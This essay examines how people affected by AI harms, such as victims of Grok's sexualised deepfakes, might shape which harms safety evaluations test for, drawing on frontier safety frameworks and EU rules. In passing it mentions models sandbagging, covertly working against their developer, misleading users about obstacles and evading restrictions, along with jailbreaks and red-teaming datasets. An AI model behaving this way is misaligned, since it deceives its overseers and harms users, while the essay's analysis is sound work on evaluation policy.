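# How people affected by AI should influence which harms safety evaluations test for

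## What is being chosen, and who counts as affected?

A safety evaluation is a planned test of whether an AI system can cause, or tends to cause, a given harm. Evaluators usually put a series of questions or scenarios to the system and study its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some tests measure a system's capabilities, in hacking or biology for instance, and others look for bad behaviour such as lying. In red teaming, a common form of evaluation, testers try to make the system behave harmfully to find its weaknesses. Developers run evaluations in-house and also bring in outside organisations. The results help developers decide whether to release a system, postpone it or make it refuse certain requests.

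No developer can test for every harm. Good tests take staff, money and access to the system, and the period before a release is short. In April 2025 The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of the newer o3 model had days. Some checks for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, required custom datasets, extra training of the model and outside experts, and OpenAI had reportedly run them only on older, less capable models. The company pointed to gains from automated testing, and its head of safety systems said it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Passing a test for one harm is also weak evidence about another. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to learn much from a test about anything outside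 the settings tested.

Someone therefore has to decide which harms get tested, in what order and with how much effort, a process called harm prioritisation. For the most severe risks, large developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on which risks they test for and what they do when a system reaches a threshold. Domain experts, people with professional or research knowledge of a harm, such as virologists or child-protection officers, have an obvious part in these decisions. What part affected people should have is less obvious and depends on the decision.

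### Five choices behind one test

An evaluator sets priorities when choosing the risk area, threat model, test scenarios, scoring rule and threshold for action. Sexual deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images that sexualise a real person without consent, illustrate all five choices. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress the people in ordinary photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimate that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over eleven days. It classed 12,995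 of them (65%) as sexualised, which implies a total of about three million.

Sexual deepfakes have to be on the list of risk areas before anyone tests for them, and victims can supply evidence that this harm belongs there. In a 2022 survey by Flynn and colleagues, which *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) cites, 14.1% of respondents (864 people) had experienced abuse involving deepfake or digitally altered images. A woman who has found such an image of herself can also describe how it affected her, which helps show how severe the harm is when it happens, though not how likely it is. She has no special insight into how likely a chatbot is to help someone make a nerve agent, or into which of the two harms to test for if there is time for only one.

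The next choice is the threat model, which describes who or what causes the harm, by which steps, and to whom. Grok's users needed only an account on a mainstream platform. Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, describe a different route, in which open-source face-swapping models, available since 2017, support nearly 200 "nudifying" programs. Testing a company's chatbot covers only the first route. A threat model can also leave out later steps in the abuse. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, count creating an image, distributing it, and threatening to do either for money as parts of the same abuse. Victims often know who distributed the image and what he demanded, but usually not what software produced it.

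An evaluation with the wrong threat model can pass something that does not work. *BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026) examined four defences that add faint noise to a photograph before its owner posts it, so that later AI edits fail. These defences protect photographs and are not AI systems, but testing them involves the same five choices. Earlier researchers had tested the defences mainly on harmless edits, such as replacing the background behind a person. Nudification changes the body and keeps the face and surroundings. Only one configuration of one method worked against nudification, and only under a condition that no real defender can guarantee.

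Test scenarios are the concrete prompts, tasks or conversations that evaluators use to test a threat model. Many of the requests to Grok sounded ordinary; The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* gives "put her in a bikini" as an example. An evaluator who wrote prompts around explicit vocabulary would miss such requests. People whose photographs have been altered can say what kind of photograph was used and, where the request was public, how the user worded it. But Qiwei and colleagues judged that testing with real photographs risks harming the people shown, even with their informed consent, so they used 648 synthetic images of clothed adults.

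Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026), a work on safer image generation, uses an AI grader that answers one yes-or-no question about whether each picture contains nudity or sexually explicit content. That may suit a filter for explicit images, but as a rule for sexual deepfakes it would pass a bikini picture of a real woman who never agreed to it and fail a nude of a person who does not exist. Qiwei and colleagues started from the person depicted and scored whether an image was sexualised, convincing and recognisable as her. Two standard measures of image similarity had almost no correlation with protection against nudity (−0.16 and −0.18, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one). The team took its scoring criteria from a US statute and published research on image-based abuse, so a scoring rule can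 reflect the victim's interests without a new consultation.

Victims could correct other scoring rules. For example, a developer might count a deepfake as harmless if it carries a label, but the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that identifying an intimate image as AI-generated does not necessarily prevent the harm. Victims cannot tell an evaluator whether an automated grader applies their criterion accurately across thousands of pictures. Nobody can tell from an image alone whether the person shown consented to it, and AFP pointed out that the Center's report on Grok did not include the number of images made without consent. An evaluator therefore has to specify in the test scenario that the person did not consent.

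The last choice is the threshold for action, the result at which a developer delays a release or withdraws a feature. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, X restricted Grok's image feature on January 14, more than two weeks after the start of the period the Center sampled. If a filter had stopped 99.9% of the estimated three million images, about 3,000 would still have gone out. Measurement can establish that number but not whether it is low enough, and on that question domain experts have less of an advantage over the women in the pictures than on any of the earlier choices. The women might well say that only zero is acceptable. That threshold would have drawbacks too, possibly a tool that refuses every edit to a photograph of a person, and they would mostly affect other people.

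### Users, victims and the public

The affected population is everyone whose interests a harm would damage, whether or not they use the system. It may include users, such as someone who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) describes a case in which users harmed the women and children in the photographs. Some of those women and children may never have opened the chatbot, so a developer who listens only to its customers could miss them. Bystanders are people who are affected even though they neither typed a request nor appear in a picture, such as someone who comes across the images while scrolling. In a UK survey cited in the *International AI Safety Report*, 17% of adults who had recently been exposed to sexual deepfakes thought they had seen images portraying minors.

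Likely victims are the people in the affected population who face well above average risk and can be identified as a group in advance. For sexual deepfakes, two sources point to different groups. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) reports almost 35,000 downloadable deepfake models, and of the more than 2,000 examined in detail, 96% targeted women, from celebrities to Instagram users with small followings. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) cites a survey in which men, younger people, people with a disability and sexual minorities were more likely to report that someone had made altered intimate images of them. The first finding measures whom toolmakers targeted, while the survey covers only what people know has happened to them and are willing to report. A woman whose image circulates in a private chat may never find out. An evaluator would have good grounds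 for inviting only women, but would still leave some victims out.

The general public here means people sampled to represent a whole population, not chosen for their exposure to a harm. Such a sample includes victims only in proportion to their numbers. At the 14.1% rate that Flynn and colleagues found, 1,000 randomly chosen adults would include about 140 people who have experienced the abuse. If a harm has affected one person in a thousand, a sample of that size would be expected to include one victim, with a 37% chance of including none. The sample also includes people who have created deepfakes of some kind, as 8% had in the UK survey behind *Behind the Deepfake*. In the same survey, 90% were concerned about deepfakes, which is useful to know, but most of that concern comes from people who have no experience of the abuse to report. Evaluators who want victims' knowledge therefore have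 to recruit victims specifically.

### The all-affected principle

Political theorists have long argued over who should take part in a decision. One answer is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to a maxim in the Codex of Justinian and its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Many of its defenders apply it to companies as well as governments, which would include AI developers.

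The principle has a circularity, which the philosopher Robert Goodin set out in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, illustrates it with a choice between one option that would change only person A's situation and another that would change only person B's. If only those whom the decision actually affects may vote, then A alone may vote if the first option wins and B alone if the second does, so nobody can draw up the list of voters until the vote is over. Yet both have a stake in the choice. Goodin's solution was to include everyone whom any possible outcome could affect, and he accepted that this would in principle give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". Lagerspetz objects that people wanted the principle in order to draw boundaries, which this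 version fails to do. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, proposes a middle course, which counts those affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the authority and capacity to take.

If an evaluation team has time for only one more test, it may have to choose between sexual deepfakes, which would harm A's group, and bad medical advice, which would harm B's. The group whose test is dropped bears the risk, so both have a claim to be heard before the team chooses. Hultin Rosenberg's version would include both groups and keep the list of affected people finite. But it depends on foresight, which in AI safety comes partly from testing, so the victims of an untested harm may be unknown because nobody tested for it. A developer that consults only the groups connected with harms already on its list will hear mostly about those harms,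 and the list will seem complete. Outside evidence can reveal what is missing. Sexual deepfakes had years of documented victims before Grok's users began making them, so xAI did not need its own test to learn who the victims would be. There is no such record for a harm that a new capability makes possible for the first time.

Including too many people also causes trouble. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that affects 1,000 people but is also voted on by a million unaffected people. Goodin had argued that this is harmless because the unaffected, with no interest at stake, vote at random and cancel one another out. Lagerspetz objects that real people with nothing at stake vote on trivial interests, mistakes and old prejudices. Even if they did vote at random, their votes would rarely cancel exactly. A million coin-toss votes typically leave a margin of around 1,000 one way or the other, enough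 for a unanimous group of 1,000 to lose about one time in six. *The All Affected Principle*, by Angell and Huseby, examines one possible remedy, which is to weight each vote by how much the decision affects the voter. Using such weights to prioritise harms would require an estimate of each group's risk, which is part of what the evaluators are trying to find out.

Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, doubts that being affected by a decision gives someone a right to make it. Rejected suitors have no vote on whom someone marries, and job candidates do not sit on the hiring committee, though the outcome affects them deeply. She finds it more plausible, though still not true in every case, that whoever decides should take the interests of those affected into account. On this view, an evaluator could have a duty to consider how omitting a test would harm deepfake victims without having to give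 them a vote on which tests to run. Fung and Gray treat such a duty as a weaker form of influence. They also describe a modest use of the principle as a "tripwire": when a decision harms someone's important interests and that person has no means of influencing it, something may be wrong and deserves investigation. This use seems the most defensible one for safety evaluations because it does not require a complete list of affected people, only attention to those who bear a risk and have no way to raise it.

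### Reasons for asking

People who favour consultation often fail to distinguish between reasons that call for different arrangements. One reason is that affected people have useful knowledge. This reason is instrumental, meaning that it depends on consultation producing better results. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) cautions that anyone who relies on instrumental reasons must take seriously the rival case for leaving decisions to those with the most expertise. If the purpose of consultation is to gather knowledge, a helpline worker who has handled hundreds of cases may be more useful than any single victim, and consultation can stop when it brings in nothing new.

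Another reason to involve affected people is that the outcome concerns them. A teenager with photographs online may know nothing about image generators, and evaluators would learn little from her, but she still stands to lose if the test is dropped. The helpline worker has no such claim. Finally, people may find a decision more acceptable if they had a say in it. *The Right to AI* (2025) makes a related argument from democratic legitimacy, that decisions affecting the public should include input from the people they affect. Interviewing three survivors in private could improve a test considerably but wouldn't make it more legitimate, because legitimacy requires an open process in which input can change something. The general public may also have a place in that process, alongside the victims.

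Consulting the people affected is harder when a harm is diffuse. Nobody can identify the victims in advance, because the loss is spread over many people, falls by chance or damages something shared. An engineered epidemic, for example, would kill people whom no one could have listed beforehand. Deepfakes can also cause diffuse harm. *Behind the Deepfake* cites a 2023 YouGov survey in which over 70% of people in the UK worried about the effect of deepfakes on coming elections, where the damage would fall on voters in general, including those who never saw a fake. Any consultation that works by inviting the people most at risk puts diffuse harms at a disadvantage, though how much weight they should get relative to harms with identifiable victims is a separate question.

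## How do developers and evaluators choose what to test now?

Large developers choose their tests in two main ways. For the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons, they follow a frontier safety framework, and a bad result can delay a release. For everyday harms, such as sexual deepfakes or dangerous medical advice, they draw on their rules for users, published lists of hazards and failures they have already seen. For example, Google DeepMind's documentation for its Gemini models reports content safety separately from advanced capabilities, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

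### OpenAI's five criteria

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out explicit criteria for putting a severe risk on the company's list. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its work on the most serious risks. The criteria may change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model came near a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

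At each covered release, OpenAI measures three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI tracks a capability if it creates a risk that meets all five criteria below. OpenAI itself placed biological weapons in a Tracked Category. The last column applies the wording of OpenAI's criteria to a harm the company does not track, the slow loss of skills among people who hand their work to an AI system.

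| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Help with biological weapons | Slow loss of users' skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path to a severe harm | Met: a novice follows a model's instructions, makes a known pathogen and releases it | Probably met: people stop practising a task and can no longer catch the system's mistakes |
| Measurable | Capability tests that closely track the potential for the harm | Met: testers can check how far a model helps with laboratory work | Doubtful: the loss depends on how people use the system over months or years |
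| Severe | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Met | Possible, if small losses add up across very many users |
| Net new | An outcome that nobody could bring about at that scale, at that cost or with that little expertise using the tools of about 2021 | Met if the model lets a novice do what used to take an expert | Disputable: calculators and satellite navigation also replaced practice |
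| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can remedy it | Met | Mostly not met: the loss is gradual and people can retrain |

Skill loss fails most clearly on the last criterion and probably on measurability too. It could still meet the high bar for severity. OpenAI adds up the losses of everyone affected, so if 300 million users each lost $1,000 of earning power, the damage would total $300 billion. A harm spread thinly across many people can therefore pass the severity test and still stay off the list because it is slow. The assumption that people can retrain is weaker for someone who never learned the skill, such as a doctor who trained with AI assistance from the first day. If a whole profession were in that position, the loss might count as irremediable, but it would take years to find out.

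Sexual deepfakes do not clearly meet the other criteria. Open-source face-swapping models appeared in 2017, well before OpenAI's baseline, so the harm is hard to call net new. The wording could still support an argument based on scale and cost, since Grok let anyone with an account do in seconds what had taken some effort. The humiliation of millions of women would meet the severity criterion only if "grave injury" includes psychological injury, which OpenAI's definition does not specify.

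A harm cannot become a Tracked Category if nobody knows how to measure it, however severe it might be. OpenAI puts some of these harms on a second list, called Research Categories, and develops threat models and better tests for them. The list includes nuclear and radiological threats, sandbagging (a model deliberately underperforming on tests) and the ability to survive and replicate without human help. A capability only needs the potential to cause or contribute to severe harm to be listed. Skill loss could in principle be added, though every current entry concerns either weapons or a model escaping control. Within the biological and chemical category, OpenAI prioritizes testing biological capabilities because biological threats could be more severe, and it uses the results as indicators for both.

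OpenAI says its other safety work addresses many harms that fall below the Preparedness Framework's bar, which it set high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. For example, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* assigns persuasion to product rules, investigations of misuse and the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the October 2026 version of the Model Spec includes "human agency" among five values and says that models should help users make their own decisions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* includes failures to follow Model Spec principles among the things the company tests for. OpenAI might therefore test for skill loss, but someone would first have to turn "human agency" into test scenarios and a scoring rule.

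OpenAI's staff write the threat models, with information from outside experts. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews and approves them. It also recommends safeguards, which senior management can accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee. OpenAI says it assesses risks using its own research and, where appropriate, feedback from academics, independent domain experts, industry bodies and the US government. It does not list people who might suffer the harm. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that the framework contains almost nothing about the evaluations, so readers have to look for them in system cards, the technical documents that accompany a release. The five criteria determine the risk area and shape the threat model, but the people who build the test decide how to word a prompt and what counts as a failed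 answer.

### Who writes the threat models elsewhere, and who checks them

Anthropic relies less on a checklist. Version 3 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from February 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi describes the policy as built on flexibility and a "strong argument", says the company can change its contents at any time, and concludes that the whole arrangement rests on trust. Anthropic makes the argument in periodic Risk Reports, where it sets out a threat model and then argues how much risk remains.

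The first autonomy threat model in Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 was sabotage. The equivalent chapter in the *Risk Report* of August 2026, "Misalignment in high-stakes settings", sets out a series of claims, including that current models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that the threat modelling itself is sufficient. An outside reader can dispute that last claim more easily than an unstated assumption, but it concerns only how a misaligned model could do damage, not whether a Risk Report should also cover other harms. Between the two reports, Anthropic also changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

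Outside review has grown quickly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive employee-like access. METR had already reviewed several Risk Reports and will publish its results. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It looks for evaluators with expertise in assessing frontier models and no financial stake in the company. Much of the evidence is sensitive. Anthropic shares even its plan for future safety work, the *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), in unredacted form only with full-time staff, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company.

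OpenAI followed in November 2026 with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether anyone would notice. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say this access falls well short of what the company had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that outsiders learn what they are missing through such conversations. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen the ones it has made.

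Even with full access, Apollo would be checking a threat model about disloyal AI systems. It might find that OpenAI's tests for subversion are poor, but it would have no particular reason to notice that nobody has tested for a harm to people outside the company. Independent review of tests is a separate safeguard from independent choice of what to test, and developers have so far mostly offered independent review.

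Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines "critical capability levels", the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause harm in those ways. Version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, added harmful manipulation, where a model could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had moved persuasion out of its framework five months earlier. Both companies employ experts and say they look for severe harm, so expertise alone evidently does not settle which harms to include.

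The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, concentrates on similar capabilities, including help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. At the same time, it created a team on criminal misuse, including child sexual abuse images. A government can put a harm with identifiable victims on a security agenda, but in this case ministers and officials made the choice. The institute relies on voluntary agreements with developers for access to unreleased models.

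The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, gives similar advice in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. It recommends that evaluators base their tests on domain expertise and detailed threat models, and seek specialists for risks outside their own field. This is plainly right for virology, where a badly specified threat model can make a dangerous AI model look safe and few people outside the field could spot the error.

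### Tests for everyday harms

Usage policies, the rules on what customers may do with a product, are one starting point for tests of everyday harm. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* explains that the team responsible for testing harmful outputs also designs the company's Usage Policy, which guides its work on child safety, elections and cybersecurity. Tests based on a policy are clear because evaluators can check whether the model helps a user break a rule. They work less well for harm that occurs within the rules, as may happen when a student lets a chatbot write every essay.

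Hazard lists let evaluators compare products from different companies. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, released version 1.0 of its AILuminate benchmark in December 2024 with more than 24,000 prompts in twelve categories, including child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, hate, privacy and indiscriminate weapons. The benchmark grades written answers to single prompts, so it would not have caught Grok's image editing and could not detect a harm that builds up over a year of reasonable answers.

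The lists also draw on one another. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares four widely used datasets of red-teaming prompts. HarmBench defines harm by a standard classification, compiled from earlier ones, that includes violence, hate and self-harm. AdvBench, a set of 500 adversarial strings, defines harm as a violation of the model's own safety constraints. If a developer's policy omits a harm, a dataset that defines harm as a breach of that policy will omit it too, so a good score is no evidence that the omission was safe.

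Developers also build tests from past failures. When OpenAI identifies a way a model fails, it often creates a fixed set of tasks to check whether later models fail the same way. Its recent evaluations check whether models mislead users about obstacles, take destructive actions or get around restrictions. It also monitors models during training and real use. These tests are realistic and keep old problems from returning, but somebody has to notice the first failure and recognise it as one. This is easy with sexual deepfakes, because a victim who finds an image knows that something has happened to her, but skill loss may produce no single incident that anyone would report.

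### Whom evaluators consult

Much of the recent advice concerns how to build a test once someone has chosen the harm. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 13, 2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than what it is able to do. The company warns against counting refusals alone. As Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on such a test but fail a person who needed support. Anthropic also recommends testing whole conversations. In its example, a user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner and gradually gets help with a romance scam. The model fails if it responds inappropriately at any point.

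Anthropic recommends that measurement specialists work with subject experts such as psychologists, biologists and political scientists. The subject experts identify realistic situations, decide what counts as harmful behaviour and describe an appropriate response. Business Standard's and Ryan's accounts of the advice mention only experts as contributors, and in the recommended conversations another AI model plays the user. Victims may also be able to help identify realistic situations and define harm. Someone who lost her savings to a romance scam could say in what order the requests came and which of them made her trust the sender. A psychologist who has treated many such people may know this too, and may know which experiences were typical. Victims' knowledge can therefore reach a test through an expert, but whether it does depends on the expert's own work.

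Anthropic does ask its users about harm in other research. Its *Societal Impacts* page describes user interviews whose findings lead to new evaluations, and a study published in March 2026 asked nearly 81,000 people what they hoped and feared from AI. The company has also announced $5 million in grants for outside research on how AI affects users' wellbeing, with guidance in *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*. Users' ordinary experiences can therefore lead to tests, and this research might well pick up skill loss. However, everyone in the March study used Claude, and a company will learn little about the people its users harm by asking those users.

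Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who design or evaluate datasets for red teaming. Some treated the work as open-ended exploration and others as classification, depending largely on their professional background. Some built datasets from scratch, while others reused existing ones or drew on real conversations. Their motivations ranged from jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) found in real use to gaps in technology or regulation. The researchers conclude that the way practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and who the user is.

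The same paper reviews earlier research and reports that affected communities are often absent from safety evaluation or included only as tokens, and that most datasets come from institutions in richer countries and use English prompts. In one study it cites, Hofmann and colleagues found that language models assigned less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgments to speakers of African-American English than to speakers of Standard American English. An evaluator who wrote every prompt in Standard American English could miss this difference even after thousands of tests.

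Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work, including engineers, product managers and outsourced testers. The participants' average age was 26, more than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming, and only two were women. The researchers found no established practice of user-centred red teaming, and subtler risks to vulnerable users went unnoticed until after release. They write that these problems often arise from the organisations themselves, through resistance, inertia and "mediocracy". They also cite earlier research in which domain experts and field workers collected data for AI projects but had little say in the design.

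Neither study shows how common these practices are. Ren and colleagues recruited interviewees through networking platforms and personal referrals, and interviewees in both studies may have had complaints or a particular interest in the subject. But the studies took place in different settings and reached a similar result, that evaluators know more about attacks on a system than about the people who use it. Neither measured whether consulting users would have led to different tests.

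### How much anyone tests for social impacts

Published evaluations give a rough idea of what developers and evaluators choose to test. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 183 evaluations published after release, looking for tests of social impacts such as bias, privacy, environmental costs and working conditions. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time in some areas, including bias and environmental impact. Academics, nonprofits and other outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and more rigorously.

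One could read this as a sensible division of labour, in which developers test for dangers that only they can examine and outsiders do the rest. But the researchers point out that only the developer can give an authoritative account of where its data came from or what it paid content moderators. In interviews, developers said they gave such disclosures low priority unless they helped sales or satisfied a regulator. Outsiders also usually get the model when the public does, so the harms left to them are often tested for only after release. Published reports may also understate what developers do, since a company can run a test without publishing the result.

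### Can harms of deployment wait?

In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) argues that the current agenda measures model risks but overlooks deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceive people or help with a cyberattack. Deployment risks come from how institutions use a system and from the society in which they use it. Orembo, who works at the policy institute Research ICT Africa, gives the examples of credit scoring that shuts informal workers out of finance and an automated welfare system that offers no appeal. She also cites a UN scientific panel's preliminary report, which described machine translations that rendered antibiotics as insecticides.

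Orembo accepts that the frontier risks deserve serious attention. But she argues that a model can pass every frontier evaluation and still cause harm in a country where courts, regulators and the press are too weak to catch its errors. Few countries in the Global South belong to the network of AI safety institutes, so most depend on evidence from elsewhere. She proposes a regional institute under the African Union, with a role for civil society groups, which often encounter such harms before any formal reporting system records them.

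A serious reply draws much of its reasoning from OpenAI's framework. Developers cannot safely wait for an engineered epidemic and then update the model, and past experience is a poor guide to a danger that has never materialised, so they have to test for it in advance. When a chatbot gives bad advice, by contrast, people complain and the developer can change it within days. Testers with little time before a release should therefore spend it on harms that nobody can correct afterwards. Orembo's own account gives this reply some support, because if many deployment risks depend on the bank, the welfare office or the appeals court, a test of the model alone could not measure them before release.

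The reply is right about the order of testing, but whether the other harms can wait depends on what correction after release achieves. In the Grok case, the conditions for later correction were about as good as one could hope for, because journalists and researchers noticed the abuse quickly, victims could complain in public and X controlled the feature. X still took more than two weeks to restrict the feature, and it could not recall every copy of the pictures.

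The case for waiting therefore conflates fixing a product with reversing the harm it caused. Developers can often do the first when they cannot do the second. A patient who takes an insecticide because of a bad translation may die, even if the developer corrects the translation next month. OpenAI's last criterion applies only to outcomes that are already severe on its scale, with thousands dead or injured. A smaller harm can be irreversible for each victim and still not count as irremediable under the framework. Some products cannot be corrected either, because developers cannot withdraw copies of a model that people have already downloaded, as they have with the thousands of deepfake models now in circulation.

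The argument from scarce time is also weaker than it looks, because some tests take far less work than others. OpenAI's checks for biological misuse have required custom datasets, extra training of the model and outside specialists. Testing a model with a few hundred requests like "put her in a bikini" requires none of that, and a bilingual pharmacist could check a sample of translated medicine labels in a day. Leaving out the quick tests would free very little time for the longer ones. Harms that develop slowly are a harder case, since no short test before release could show that users will lose a skill over several years. For these harms, it makes sense to wait for evidence, provided that someone starts collecting it at release rather than after complaints arrive.

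Correcting a harm after release also requires that someone who can act on it finds out. OpenAI's monitoring of real use may well catch a model that deceives its user. But when a bank's scoring system rejects a market trader's loan application, the trader has probably never used the system herself. She may not know that it played a part, and in the countries Orembo describes, she may find no regulator or court able to tell her.

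## Do laws and standards require affected people to be consulted?

European and international rules on AI risk usually encourage organisations to consult affected people but do not require it. The clearest demand for consultation is in the United Nations' guidance for business, which creates no new legal obligations. Several of the rules cover impact assessments done after the developer has chosen its tests. A bank might learn from such an assessment that a credit-scoring system could harm market traders, but by then the developer has usually finished testing it.

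### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that arise specifically from the most advanced capabilities. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts, and developers may show compliance by other means. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for these models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission is to begin enforcing them a year later.

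A developer that signs the Code must always examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also list other possible risks and decide which are systemic. For that list, it has to draw on a set of examples that includes discrimination, threats to public mental health and non-consensual intimate images, so sexual deepfakes should be considered even if the developer consults nobody. The developer could still decide that they are not systemic, because a systemic risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and free face-swapping software is much older than those models. The Code treats this link to advanced capabilities as essential and growth with a model's reach as only a contributing characteristic, so victims could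 not rely solely on the argument that a mainstream chatbot gave the abuse a much wider reach.

Measure 3.1 of the Code lists eight kinds of method a developer can use to gather background information about a risk, including literature reviews, studies of past incidents and expert interviews. The last on the list is "lay interviews, surveys, community consultations, or other participatory research methods", which could examine a model's effects on people, including vulnerable groups. The developer chooses which methods to use and can leave this one out. If it does consult people, it has to take what they say into account when it compiles its list of risks, and under Measure 3.2 the information will also inform the design of its evaluations.

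There is a good case for leaving the method open, because evaluators would learn a lot about nerve agents from an expert panel and very little from a community consultation. But for manipulation, someone who has lost money to a romance scam can describe how the conversation went. A survey would still miss some cases, since Samwald and colleagues are particularly concerned about influence that people cannot reasonably detect and so would not know to report. The Code makes consultation optional for both risks. A narrower duty to consult, covering only harms that people can describe from experience, would secure the useful consultations without requiring pointless ones.

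The Code also affects who designs and runs the tests. Evaluation teams need technical skill and knowledge of the risk. The suggested qualifications are a doctorate or equivalent research experience, a published evaluation method, or three years' work in a relevant field. An experienced helpline worker could probably meet the last of these, but having been harmed would not in itself qualify a victim. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. That is much longer than the few days that testers of OpenAI's o3 reportedly had, and long enough to interview some victims before writing the prompts.

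Developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk. They must state whether outside input influences the decision to go ahead with a model and, if so, by what process. A developer could comply by stating that it doesn't.

Affected people have more ways to reach the developer after a model is released. The Code's examples of monitoring include anonymous reporting channels and frequent dialogues with affected stakeholders. Developers must also report serious incidents, including serious harm to someone's mental health, within 15 days of learning that their model was involved. They use what they learn from monitoring and incidents when they next identify risks. A woman seriously harmed by a deepfake could therefore influence later tests without being consulted, if the developer hears about her case.

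### Impact assessments and voluntary standards

Article 27 of the AI Act would cover a case like the market trader's if it arose in the EU. It requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they deploy it. According to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, these are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain other systems, including credit scoring. The assessment must include the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm to them, according to the European Commission's *Article 27*. The bank would thus have to identify groups such as informal workers, but it would not have to consult any of them. Recital 96, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, suggests only that organisations could involve representatives of affected groups.

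The Article 27 duty has not started yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the Omnibus, a package of amendments, moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date is for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, so it should apply to Article 27. In its assessment, the bank must take account of information from the system's provider. The provider's tests can inform the assessment, but the assessment comes too late to influence those tests.

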